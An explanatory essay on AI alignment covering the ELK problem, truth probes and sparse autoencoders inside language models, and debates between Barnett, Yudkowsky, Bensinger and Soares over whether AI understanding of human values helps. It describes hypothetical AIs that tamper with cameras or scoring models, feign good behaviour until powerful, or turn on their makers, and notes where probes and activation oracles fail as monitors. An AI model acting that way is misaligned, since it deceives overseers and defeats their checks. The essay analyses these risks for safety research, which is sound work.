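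Some plans might put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, and people watching the video would approve. But to predict the misleading video, the predictor's calculations would have to include the fake or the tampering. Christiano and his colleagues wanted to extract that information, which they called latent knowledge. They proposed training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

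People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two reporters would give the same answers in those situations. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
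|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples cover only the first two rows, so they can't favour the direct translator. If the people who label them make mistakes, the examples will favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes.

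Christiano and his colleagues considered many remedies and looked for a counterexample to each. One remedy was to have a person secretly exploit a weakness in the camera and then label the video, so that a reporter imitating an ordinary viewer would get the label wrong. But a reporter could still do well by simulating an extremely thorough person who checks for every weakness that humans know about. It would fail only when the AI exploited something that no human understands.

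Another remedy is to train the reporter to be simple. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, whereas the direct translator only has to find the relevant information in the predictor. Simplicity favours the translator when the predictor is small. But if the predictor represents the room in terms of quantum fields, the translation could be more complicated than the model of a person.

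The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his colleagues developed this work, later ran a competition for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator could pass this test without being any more honest, by using the internal state as a random number to choose among the situations that would look the same to a person.

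These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and his colleagues rejected any method that failed for even one conceivable predictor, because they wanted a method that would work however an AI thought. They thought ordinary training on easy questions might produce the direct translator. They also didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or only 5% of the remaining problem.

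Christiano and his colleagues restricted themselves to clear cases. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake has stolen it. If someone replaced its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, it would be less clear whether the original diamond was still there. They left such questions aside. Arbital's question about carbon-14 is of this kind. They thought that a truthful reporter for clear cases might be enough to use AI safely, because people could avoid plans with doubtful outcomes and leave the harder questions for later.

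### Would a solution prove too much?

The 2022 post *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that the clear cases can't be separated so easily from the rest. It considers a method that trains a reporter on correct answers to easy questions, and guarantees that the reporter will never answer "yes" when the truth is "no" and will correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The method could then add that case to its training examples and start again. If it could keep doing this, the reporter might eventually answer every question correctly, including questions that depend on human values, even though the original examples were purely factual.

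The post's author illustrated the difficulty with a pet dog. Suppose a surgical robot replaces every molecule of the dog with its mirror image. The dog seems healthy but will starve, because its body can't use food made of ordinary molecules. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to a diamond. A reporter trained on examples of healthy dogs from someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have to treat this change as important for dogs but not for diamonds, and treat turning the dog to face the other way as harmless. The author thought this required information about what people value in dogs, which the training examples didn't contain.

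Several readers replied that repeating the process can't create information that was missing from the original examples. It seems to work only because the method treats its own conclusions as certain. If each new answer has a 99% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 answers are all correct is 37%. The author suggested training separate reporters on data from different sensors and accepting only the answers they agreed on. Another reader pointed out that sensors in the same world are never completely independent, so the reporters might make the same mistakes.

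Another reply showed that a guarantee of handling one more case each round is too weak. A reporter that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology could meet it by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay each time. It would improve forever without learning to classify any harder essays. The author agreed that the argument needed a stronger guarantee, such as solving a certain share of the remaining cases.

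Others proposed letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". A planner could then choose a future in which the diamond is clearly safe, and the reporter would never have to determine whether a diamond that someone had taken apart and reassembled was the same one. This would help a great deal in practice, but the reporter would still have to classify the mirror-image dog as ambiguous, even though it might look exactly like a clear case.

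The author never found a proof that such a method is impossible. Judging by the replies, the difficulty comes mostly from the promise never to say "yes" wrongly. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs can do well on new photographs, but nobody can guarantee that it will never make a mistake. The argument is a good reason to distrust any such guarantee for human concepts, but it doesn't rule out a reporter that is right nearly all the time.

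### Looking for "true" inside a language model

Researchers can now look for concepts inside real networks. When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. If a probe could detect whether a model represents a statement as true, it would be a simple version of the reporter that Christiano and his colleagues wanted.

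Probes often work very well on statements like those they were trained on, but they can fail badly on others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", which raised the suspicion that they had detected something merely correlated with truth.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this in every layer of four models. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences but scored about 0 on negated ones, almost always ranking the false statement above the true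 one. This would happen if they had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together.

Probes from the middle layers handled negation well but did much worse on questions that required reasoning, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues concluded that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements on a larger Llama model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, also worked on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did about as badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false statement.

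Ying and colleagues designed the dishonesty test to find out whether probes detect what is true or what the user expects. This is very close to the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. In ordinary examples, people expect true statements, so the labels can't distinguish truth from expectation.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every one of them. The model therefore contains a direction that separates true from false across all these cases, and the narrower training examples failed to identify it. This is more encouraging than one would expect from the human simulator. However, the researchers could include examples of lying to please an expert because they knew when the model was doing it, and nobody could label examples of tampering that no human can detect.

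Smaller changes in the data cause smaller losses. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical answers lost about 0.03 on the same scale when the specialty changed and about 0.10 when the language style changed. Their performance was less consistent on other question sets, so the paper recommends them for monitoring within one dataset, not as a standalone safety check.

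### Letting the model supply the concepts

A probe can find only the concepts someone thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. This might reveal the concepts in the model's own ontology, but the evidence so far is mixed.

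*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether autoencoder features could detect if a question can be answered. The best features were about 0.8 accurate on familiar data, compared with 0.9 for linear probes, and their results on new datasets varied widely. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's own activations scored 0.998 out of 1 on a set of images, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the classifier had more help from labels, but it suggests that the autoencoders missed information that was easy to find. According to the paper, a feature may also detect a concept accurately while covering only part of it.

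The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger autoencoders may divide concepts into narrower combinations instead of only adding concepts that smaller ones missed. The random starting point can also affect the features, although *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a related method that gives more consistent results. Autoencoders sometimes do better than the original activations, as in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), where they improved the classification of unfamiliar kinds of images.

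New combinations of familiar concepts pose a more serious problem for the partial-comprehension claim. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data combines concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. When a network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on the missing combination. A molecular smile is a similar case, since smiles and molecules are both familiar. In the toy example, sparse coding recovered all the concepts, so the fault was in the probes and autoencoders rather than the network. A probe's failure on a strange case therefore doesn't prove that the model represents it wrongly.

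### When the model changes

The original worry on Arbital was that an agent would reorganise its world model after someone had found the concept of diamond in it. Developers now produce a similar change whenever they continue to train a network. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes that matched a model early in training did no better than chance after 1,500 more training steps. Working out how the activations had shifted made it possible to restore the probes, but a simple rotation was not enough to describe the shift.

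Later training can also move a concept without destroying it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) studied a model's distinction between reasoning and recalling facts before and after reinforcement learning. A new probe could still find the distinction afterward, but its direction had turned by an average of about 63 degrees, based on the reported cosine of 0.45. Ying and colleagues tested truth probes trained on ordinary statements on lies told to please an expert. The probes scored 0.74 in the original version of the large Llama model they studied, but only 0.62 in the version its developers had trained as a chatbot.

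Some concepts move less than this. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text and found that they transferred with little loss between the original and final versions of several models. While reading the text, the final models represented authorship in much the same way as the originals, but they represented it differently just before answering.

Language models may be able to do some of the translation themselves. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. These oracles could describe facts and bad tendencies that developers had trained into a model, even when the text that model was reading didn't mention them. They are the closest thing yet to the reporter that Christiano and his colleagues described. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that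 further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. An auditor who relied on such an oracle might wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden knowledge or bad tendencies.

Finding a concept inside an AI is also different from making the AI act on it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions that detect a concept with directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. At the main layer tested, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering in any of the six combinations of model and concept. A designer who found an AI's concept of "diamond" would still have to make the AI pursue diamonds.

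All this work addresses unknown representation, mostly in clear cases such as whether Paris is in France. It gives good reason to think that people can find many human concepts inside a network, and find them again after the network changes, if they have suitable examples. It hardly addresses unknown substrate, because researchers trained these probes with labels that people already knew how to give. Someone who has never heard of neutrons, for example, can't label a diamond made of carbon-14.

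## How the claim differs from the genie argument

The genie argument is that even if an AI has every concept its makers could ask for, it may still pursue something other than what they want. People often confuse this with the partial-comprehension claim, partly because the same writers made both, sometimes with the same examples.

### The Outcome Pump

The usual starting point is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes, although the wish-granting device in it understands nothing. A man in a wheelchair sees that his elderly mother can't get out of a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, whose time machine resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. He can also set the probability that each outcome causes a reset. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1%, the odds on a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

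The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the man holds up a photograph for its scanner to identify his mother. He then sets the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which would almost certainly cause a reset if pressed, but a burning beam crushes the man before he can reach it.

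He could have ruled out explosions, but then his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. To rule out every bad rescue, he would have to tell the Pump how much weight he gives to burns, his mother's terror, the death of the family dog, and everything else he cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that the only safe genie is one that shares all its owner's standards of judgement.

The Pump can't misunderstand its owner, because it has no concepts. The story is about how much a safe objective would have to contain, as Yudkowsky insisted in his May 2024 note. He added that he would have used an AI as the example if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. But readers had some reason to take it differently, because the Pump lacks the common sense that any human rescuer would have, which makes a machine with common sense look like the remedy.

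### Bensinger's reply to Loosemore

Bensinger's 2013 essay explains why common sense might not be enough. It opens with someone asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. He wonders whether the machine was too stupid to understand him, too weak to help him, or built to hate him, and rejects all three explanations. Bensinger answers that the machine knew what he meant and didn't care.

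He was responding to Richard Loosemore, who thought this kind of disaster made no sense. Loosemore argued that a machine that couldn't tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be just as confused about other things. It might not realise, for example, that a million amps would fry its circuits. Such a machine would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand its makers, probably better than they understood themselves. But he argued that programmers have to write the utility function of the seed AI it grows from before either they or the seed understands human values in detail. By the time the AI understands those values, it judges every possible change to itself by the utility function it already has. If that function counts paperclips, the AI can predict that its makers would be horrified, but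 also that adopting their values would mean fewer paperclips.

To fix the problem by telling the seed to do what they mean, its programmers would have to write that instruction in code before the machine contained anything able to interpret it. They couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to program its own seed. Bensinger also doubted that teaching a machine to understand meaning in general would be easier than teaching it human preferences directly. Meaning might be thousands of separate problems, and a machine that understood an order would still have a lot of freedom in carrying it out. He accepted that someone might discover how to make an AI care about its programmers' true intentions, but said this would solve the problem of making AI safe rather than avoid it.

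He expected intelligence to come first because it is useful for almost any goal, and because programmers can easily reward a machine for getting smarter but can't easily reward it for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas. He also thought that a slightly clumsy machine could keep improving its abilities, while a half-good machine that edited its own values was as likely to make them worse as better.

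Yudkowsky warned in the comments that many flawed designs would seem to work while the AI was less capable than people. For example, an AI trained with a reward button might behave well as long as it couldn't outwit its makers. When it became nearly as clever as they were, it would have a reason to assure them that the button had taught it morality. Later it could turn all the matter it could reach into reward-button circuits.

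Bensinger's answer to Loosemore is sound, since a machine's eventual intelligence can't have guided the people who wrote its first code. But the answer depends on timing, because if a machine that understands people arrives early and isn't dangerous, programmers can consult it before they give a more powerful AI its objective. A later critic complained that Bensinger's essay assumes a hand-written utility function. He thought the essay showed only that an AI might ignore its makers' intentions, although people used it to argue that an AI very probably would.

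### Where the fault lies and whether it lasts

The phrase "learn human values" causes much of the confusion because it has two meanings, which one participant finally separated in an argument about Hibbard's plan. In the first, engineers train a system to recognise human happiness while AI is still weak, then install what it has learned as a more powerful AI's objective. In the second, an AI learns about human values by itself, as it learns about chemistry or the weather. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about the installed concept, and neither doubted that a superintelligence could learn about human values by itself.

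In the genie argument, the fault is in the AI's objective, not its world model. The objective might be a crude version of what people value or might have nothing to do with people. In the partial-comprehension claim, the fault is a learned concept that is wrong in edge cases, and that concept could be in the world model or the objective.

A mistake in an AI's concept can last longer if engineers copy the concept into the AI's objective. Suppose an AI's concept of a smile includes molecular smiles in March, and by June the AI has learned enough about people to exclude them. If the concept is only part of its world model, that learning corrects the mistake. If engineers copied the March version into the objective, the AI will know in June that people would reject molecular smiles, but will make them anyway. The partial-comprehension claim explains why the objective was wrong to begin with,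 and the genie argument explains why it stays wrong after the AI learns more.

In 2023, Bensinger gave a general reason for the difference, writing that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. Someone who reasons badly about biochemistry will probably make mistakes in economics too, and each failed prediction is a chance to correct the fault. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict chemical reactions as well as one that does.

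A commenter called 1a3orn replied that training can penalise anything its designers choose. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, training will penalise indecent behaviour as much as false beliefs. The corrections can also become more precise as the AI improves. For instance, an AI that has learned never to lie can then learn that it may lie to Nazis to protect someone.

Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose designers want it to care about diamonds. The AI might instead care about calculating the digits of pi, and make diamonds for now because it believes this is the best way to be able to calculate them later. Training would reward it just as much as an AI that really wanted diamonds. He added that designers can't penalize an AI for destroying the world, because they wouldn't survive to do it.

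As 1a3orn argued, training puts pressure on behaviour, including moral behaviour, but it does so only in the situations that come up in training, where many different objectives may lead to the same behaviour. The partial-comprehension claim rests on the same difficulty, since a limited set of examples fits many different concepts.

More intelligence may not always fix the AI's world model either. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2008, in a discussion with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He expected a hostile AI to have an accurate idea of what people approve of, because it would need this to manipulate them. But that idea would cover approval won through bribes, deception and appeals to religious authority as readily as approval won through kindness. The AI would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had a thousand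 years to think, because they would never reach that point and the answer wouldn't help predict their behavior. It would therefore lack that concept, though Yudkowsky thought the step from its existing model of people to something like morality might be fairly short.

### "One of communication"

One passage in *Magical Categories* seems to contradict the genie argument. Yudkowsky wrote that novices think the problem is forcing an AI to do what they want when it would rather follow its own desires, but that the real problem was "one of communication". He meant that people would have to convey the boundaries of a category such as "good", and that no training data they could give an AI "during its childhood" would fully define those boundaries.

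Zack Davis pointed out that this fits badly with the slogan that the AI will know but won't care. The passage seems to mean that the AI won't care because it won't know. The outlook would change if people could teach an AI goodness from labelled examples, or get much closer to doing so than Yudkowsky thought possible in 2008. Davis still concluded that AI might kill people, though for somewhat different reasons from those Yudkowsky had given.

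Another participant defended the passage by stressing the word "childhood", arguing that the AI will understand goodness eventually, but its makers have to convey the idea early, while they can still shape what the AI wants. This reading is plausible, and it fits Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant by a smile. But Davis's point still stands, because the passage still contains a prediction about what an early AI can learn from examples, and that prediction could be wrong.

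The same participant went on to separate three claims that he thought Yudkowsky had made:

- Weak AI systems will have great difficulty learning concepts such as happiness.
- By the time an AI does understand what people want, they will have little control over its training.
- Even if people and the AI shared a perfectly clear concept, nobody would know how to make the AI pursue it.

It is possible to accept the third claim and reject the first, as Arbital's discussion of edge instantiation illustrates. The broom that floods the workshop may understand Mickey completely. The claim about timing connects the other two by explaining why an early misunderstanding would matter even if the AI later corrected it.

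### What Barnett claimed in 2023

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. That October, Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic.

Barnett accepted that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. His argument was about value identification, which he thought required a function that people can consult, one that takes a description of an outcome and rates how good the outcome is. He didn't think an AI that understands people was enough, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent. He thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function, with judgements nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, and he expected its successors to close most of the remaining gap.

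He quoted several passages to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the flooded workshop "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI. He also said the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI's search for actions to the result. Soares had written elsewhere that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". According to an Arbital page, a function that could take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence.

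Barnett concluded that MIRI had once described two hard problems, specifying a good objective and making an AI pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. He said he wasn't claiming that the second was solved.

Barnett's argument doesn't require human values to be simple. Another commenter, Martin Randall, observed that GPT-4 was about a thousand times as large as the human genome, so it had plenty of room for complicated values. Barnett agreed that simplicity wasn't his main point. He cared that developers now had a description of human values that was easy to obtain and use, whatever its size.

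### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because it made it harder to get the right thing into an AI's preferences, a different and much deeper problem than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared GPT-4 to a better ball bearing for a perpetual motion machine. Such a bearing might be useful if anyone could build the machine, but it is no reason to expect that they can. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4, so he hadn't written his older explanations to prevent this misunderstanding.

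Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim Barnett never made. The objection was fair, since Barnett had written about a function that people could use now, not about whether a superintelligence would understand them. But the distinction between predictions and preferences also applies to a usable function, and Barnett accepted that distinction. The remaining disagreement was about how much of the original difficulty had been in finding the function.

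One reader put the disagreement in terms of information. If human values are complex, an AI's preferences have to hit a very small target. Barnett could reply that a short line of code now specifies that target, roughly "call GPT and ask it what's good". A defender of MIRI answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe.

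Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is too slow to judge every decision an AI makes and doesn't know enough about the circumstances. A language model built into the AI could keep up and use everything the AI knew. That is an advantage, but the telephone example still shows that a short instruction isn't enough. The AI has to act on the answers, and the answers have to stay reliable when the AI searches for plans that will get favorable ones.

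A commenter called gallabytes made a different historical charge, that Yudkowsky had clearly thought AIs wouldn't understand human concepts until they were superintelligent, or very nearly so. Everyone agreed that he had expected a superintelligence to understand people, and gallabytes argued that the dispute was about AIs before that point. Barnett offered some evidence for the charge, a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Another reader took the exchange to be about how soon one ability would follow the other, with no bearing on how hard it would be to make AI safe.

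Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language abilities so early, before AI could match people in general scientific ability. But he denied that they had considered language ability a major part of the problem. He didn't think Yudkowsky would have been much relieved to hear in 2008 that machines would master language years before superintelligence, and he asked how, specifically, this would help. Gallabytes suggested making AI systems think in text that people can read. Bensinger thought ideas like this might be worth pursuing but didn't solve a major part of the problem.

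Bensinger is probably right about what Yudkowsky would have said. Even so, the forecast matters to Bensinger's own 2013 essay, where he argued that nobody could hand the problem of human values to an AI, because people could trust only an AI they had already made safe with it. GPT-4 could discuss human values in detail, and it wasn't powerful enough to take over the world if its own objectives were wrong. Programmers therefore have a source of help that Bensinger didn't consider in the essay, although they still have to find a way to use it.

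The two sides also disagreed about the cauldron. Bensinger said the example was about a gap in theory, because nobody could write a simple formal description of a process that would fill a cauldron without serious side effects. He said it hadn't occurred to MIRI to ask when a trained network would manage it. A commenter called dsj replied that MIRI had said repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do small, everyday tasks safely, and that GPT-4 was roughly such an AI. Bensinger's account explains why MIRI wasn't impressed by GPT-4, but dsj's is closer to how most people would understand a talk that calls the flood realistic.

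### Soares and what is worth optimising for

Soares had more trouble following Barnett's argument than Yudkowsky did, and tried several times to restate it. He estimated that choosing something worth pursuing was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Within the smaller part, he distinguished between answering moral dilemmas and finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for".

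In his example of a dilemma, a woman called Alice is in labour and needs to get to hospital, but the car has a flat tyre. It is easy to know that one should call an ambulance, but much harder to describe a future that would still be good after a very powerful AI had done everything possible to bring it about. Someone could give excellent advice about Alice, and about a thousand other dilemmas, without being able to describe such a future.

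Barnett replied that GPT-4's knowledge of morality went far beyond knowing when to call an ambulance. He also asked whether ordinary people could identify what was robustly worth optimising for, and if not, whether anyone could. Soares said that ordinary people couldn't do it directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by telling an AI how to find out what is good instead of trying to describe it. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which, roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on that.

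When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on data from 1990 or earlier, before his own intellectual community had written anything, and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He called the test only tangential, since such proposals contain very little of what makes a future good, but a model that invented one by itself would have shown some deep and original thinking.

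The test would mostly measure originality. Nearly everyone alive in 1990 would have failed it, including many people with excellent moral judgement. A model might also pass without much original thought, because philosophers had already proposed that what is good for someone is what they would want if fully informed, and applying that idea to machines is a smaller step than inventing it. The result would be weak evidence of whether the model's concept of human values was accurate in strange cases.

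Soares applied the partial-comprehension claim to reflection instead of smiles when he explained why he wouldn't tell a superintelligence to do what a human would want after reflection, according to a language model's concept of a human. He thought subtle flaws in the model's picture of how people reflect would grow into large differences in the final result, though he thought most of the danger lay elsewhere.

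The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to doubt that such flaws are always serious. Image classifiers can make mistakes that no person would, especially on pictures altered to fool them. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data, and an AI with alien motivations might be reliable in a similar way. But the essay describes it as extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down opportunities for power if their drives are strange.

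### Two meanings of "human values"

Another commenter concluded that the sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while MIRI meant something like the result of coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could supply human values in Barnett's sense, and so could a stranger in the street. Finding them in MIRI's sense might require new moral ideas as hard to come up with as new scientific theories. The commenter wasn't sure that MIRI's definition was coherent.

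This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised developers to begin with an AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. According to Arbital, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Such an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good. Yudkowsky had also set a modest goal for "alignment", the usual word for making an AI pursue what its makers intend. He wrote that he meant an AI that very probably wouldn't kill everyone, not one that agreed perfectly with human values.

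Bensinger agreed that the disagreement wasn't about moral philosophy. He would have been satisfied with an AI that built the equipment to copy human brains onto computers and then shut itself down, without considering a hard ethical question. He thought even this objective would take a lot of information to specify, and that nobody knew how to get it into an AI reliably.

It may seem that a better world model should make this easier, since an AI that already has a concept of human welfare needs only to be pointed at it. One commenter explained why that might not help. Suppose training favours objectives that need less information to specify, and each additional bit halves an objective's chance of being the one the AI acquires. The numbers here are invented:

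| | Bits needed for "what people value" | Bits needed for "what the raters approve of" | How much likelier the wrong objective is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor world model | 1,010 | 1,000 | About 1,000 times |
| Good world model | 110 | 100 | About 1,000 times |

The better world model makes both objectives much easier to specify, but the gap between them is still 10 bits, so the wrong one is still 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. This calculation assumes that both objectives do equally well in training. If designers can find and correctly label examples where what the raters approve of differs from what people value, they can rule out the wrong objective, however simple it is.

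### Does good behaviour count as evidence?

Several of Barnett's critics said that GPT-4 had merely learned to predict human preferences. One reader asked how they knew. GPT-4 could describe good behaviour and usually behaved as people wanted, and nobody had looked inside it and found that it didn't care. If the claim that a model doesn't really care means anything, some possible observation should count against it.

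A commenter called Max H replied that a language model produces only probabilities for the next piece of text, and that he saw little reason to think this involved anything like human motives. He said he would certainly accept that a complete simulation of a human brain had preferences. That standard is clear but very demanding, and an AI could pursue a dangerous objective without resembling a brain at all. Vojta Kovarik, who also thought the problem had never been about prediction, was by contrast willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful AIs care robustly, so that they wouldn't also care about other things or stop caring in new situations.

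Barnett later complained that people kept responding as if he had said only that language models understood instructions, when his point was that they followed them. One critic replied that the older writers had expected this too. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described years in which AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter, until an AI that has seemed cooperative turns on its makers. Barnett answered that this scenario would apply only if today's models were pretending to be helpful as part of a plan to take power, which he didn't believe.

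The critic pointed out that Bostrom's story doesn't require pretence. Bostrom also imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by behaving as the sponsor wishes. Once it is clever enough, it finds that it can make him happier by implanting electrodes in his brain. It has the same goal throughout and never deceives anyone. Barnett accepted that something like this was plausible. He still maintained that the evidence so far should make people significantly more optimistic, although it didn't show the problem was solved.

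Barnett was right that GPT-4's good behaviour should make people more optimistic, though perhaps not by as much as he thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was critical of Barnett's argument but noted that people would have been alarmed if GPT-4 had lacked common-sense morality. Its good behaviour must therefore be some evidence for optimism, but the evidence is weak if a sincere AI, a deceptive one and Bostrom's example of an AI that aims to please its sponsor would all have behaved well at that level of ability.

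### What each claim predicts

The table compares the claims' predictions about a model that answers everyday moral questions well. The partial-comprehension claim has two rows because a faulty concept has different effects in the world model than in the objective.

| Claim | Its answers about strange cases on which people agree | Its behaviour | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
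| AI will not understand human values | Often wrong | Blunders even in ordinary situations | Its good answers to everyday questions already do |
| Partial comprehension in the world model | Often wrong | Makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations, even if it is trying to help | Correct answers about strange cases that its training data doesn't discuss |
| Partial comprehension in the objective | May be right | Good in familiar situations, but pursues the wrong thing in some strange ones | Good behaviour in strange situations where it has a lot of freedom to act |
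| Genie argument | Right | Whatever serves its objective, which may look good while it is weak | Good behaviour when it could safely do otherwise, or direct evidence of what it pursues |
| Barnett's claim about value identification | About as good as a person's | No prediction | Answers that are clearly worse than an ordinary person's |

The claim that an AI's world model only partly captures human values is distinct from the genie argument, and either could be true without the other. Researchers can test the first claim by asking the model questions. Wrong answers about strange cases would support it, but would not show what the model pursues.

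The claims are much harder to separate when they concern the AI's objective. Barnett thought there was a better than even chance that developers could build a safe AI of roughly human ability by using a future language model to score its actions during training. Daniel Kokotajlo asked what such an AI would end up pursuing. It might pursue outcomes that the scoring model rates highly, outcomes that the model would rate highly if nobody had interfered with it, or outcomes that are actually good for people. An AI with any of these objectives could behave well throughout training. The objectives would lead to different behavior once the AI found a way to tamper with the scoring model, or a piece of text that fooled it.

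If the AI then tampers with its scores, one observer might say that it learned a slightly wrong concept of "good", and another that it knows what is good and doesn't care. Both descriptions could fit the same machine. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy. More varied examples might correct an objective that is a faulty version of what people value, but they wouldn't fix an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and has worked out that it should behave well until it can.

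## Natural abstractions: whether different learners reach the same concepts

Designers would need fewer carefully varied examples if AI systems tended to learn human concepts anyway. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks they often do. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of his work, states his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would reach because of how the world is structured.

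Wentworth's usual example is a tree. Someone standing across a field can't detect the exact positions of the tree's molecules, because random motion in the intervening air wipes out that information. She can detect features such as the tree's size and the shape of its leaves, which also help her predict what other trees will be like. A person or machine with limited memory would do well to keep this information and discard the rest.

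### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave exact conditions under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain its observations but that nobody observes directly. If X₁ and X₂ are two observations, a latent variable Λ is a natural latent when it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
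- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. In a simplified version, a sealed tank is at either 20 or 30 degrees, with equal probability, and a thermometer at each end has an independent error of up to 2 degrees. Redundancy holds because either reading reveals the temperature. For example, if one thermometer reads 28.5, the gas must be at 30 degrees. Mediation also holds, because the errors are independent, so someone who knows the temperature can't use one reading to improve her prediction of the other. The temperature is therefore a natural latent. The first thermometer's error isn't, because the second thermometer gives no information about it.

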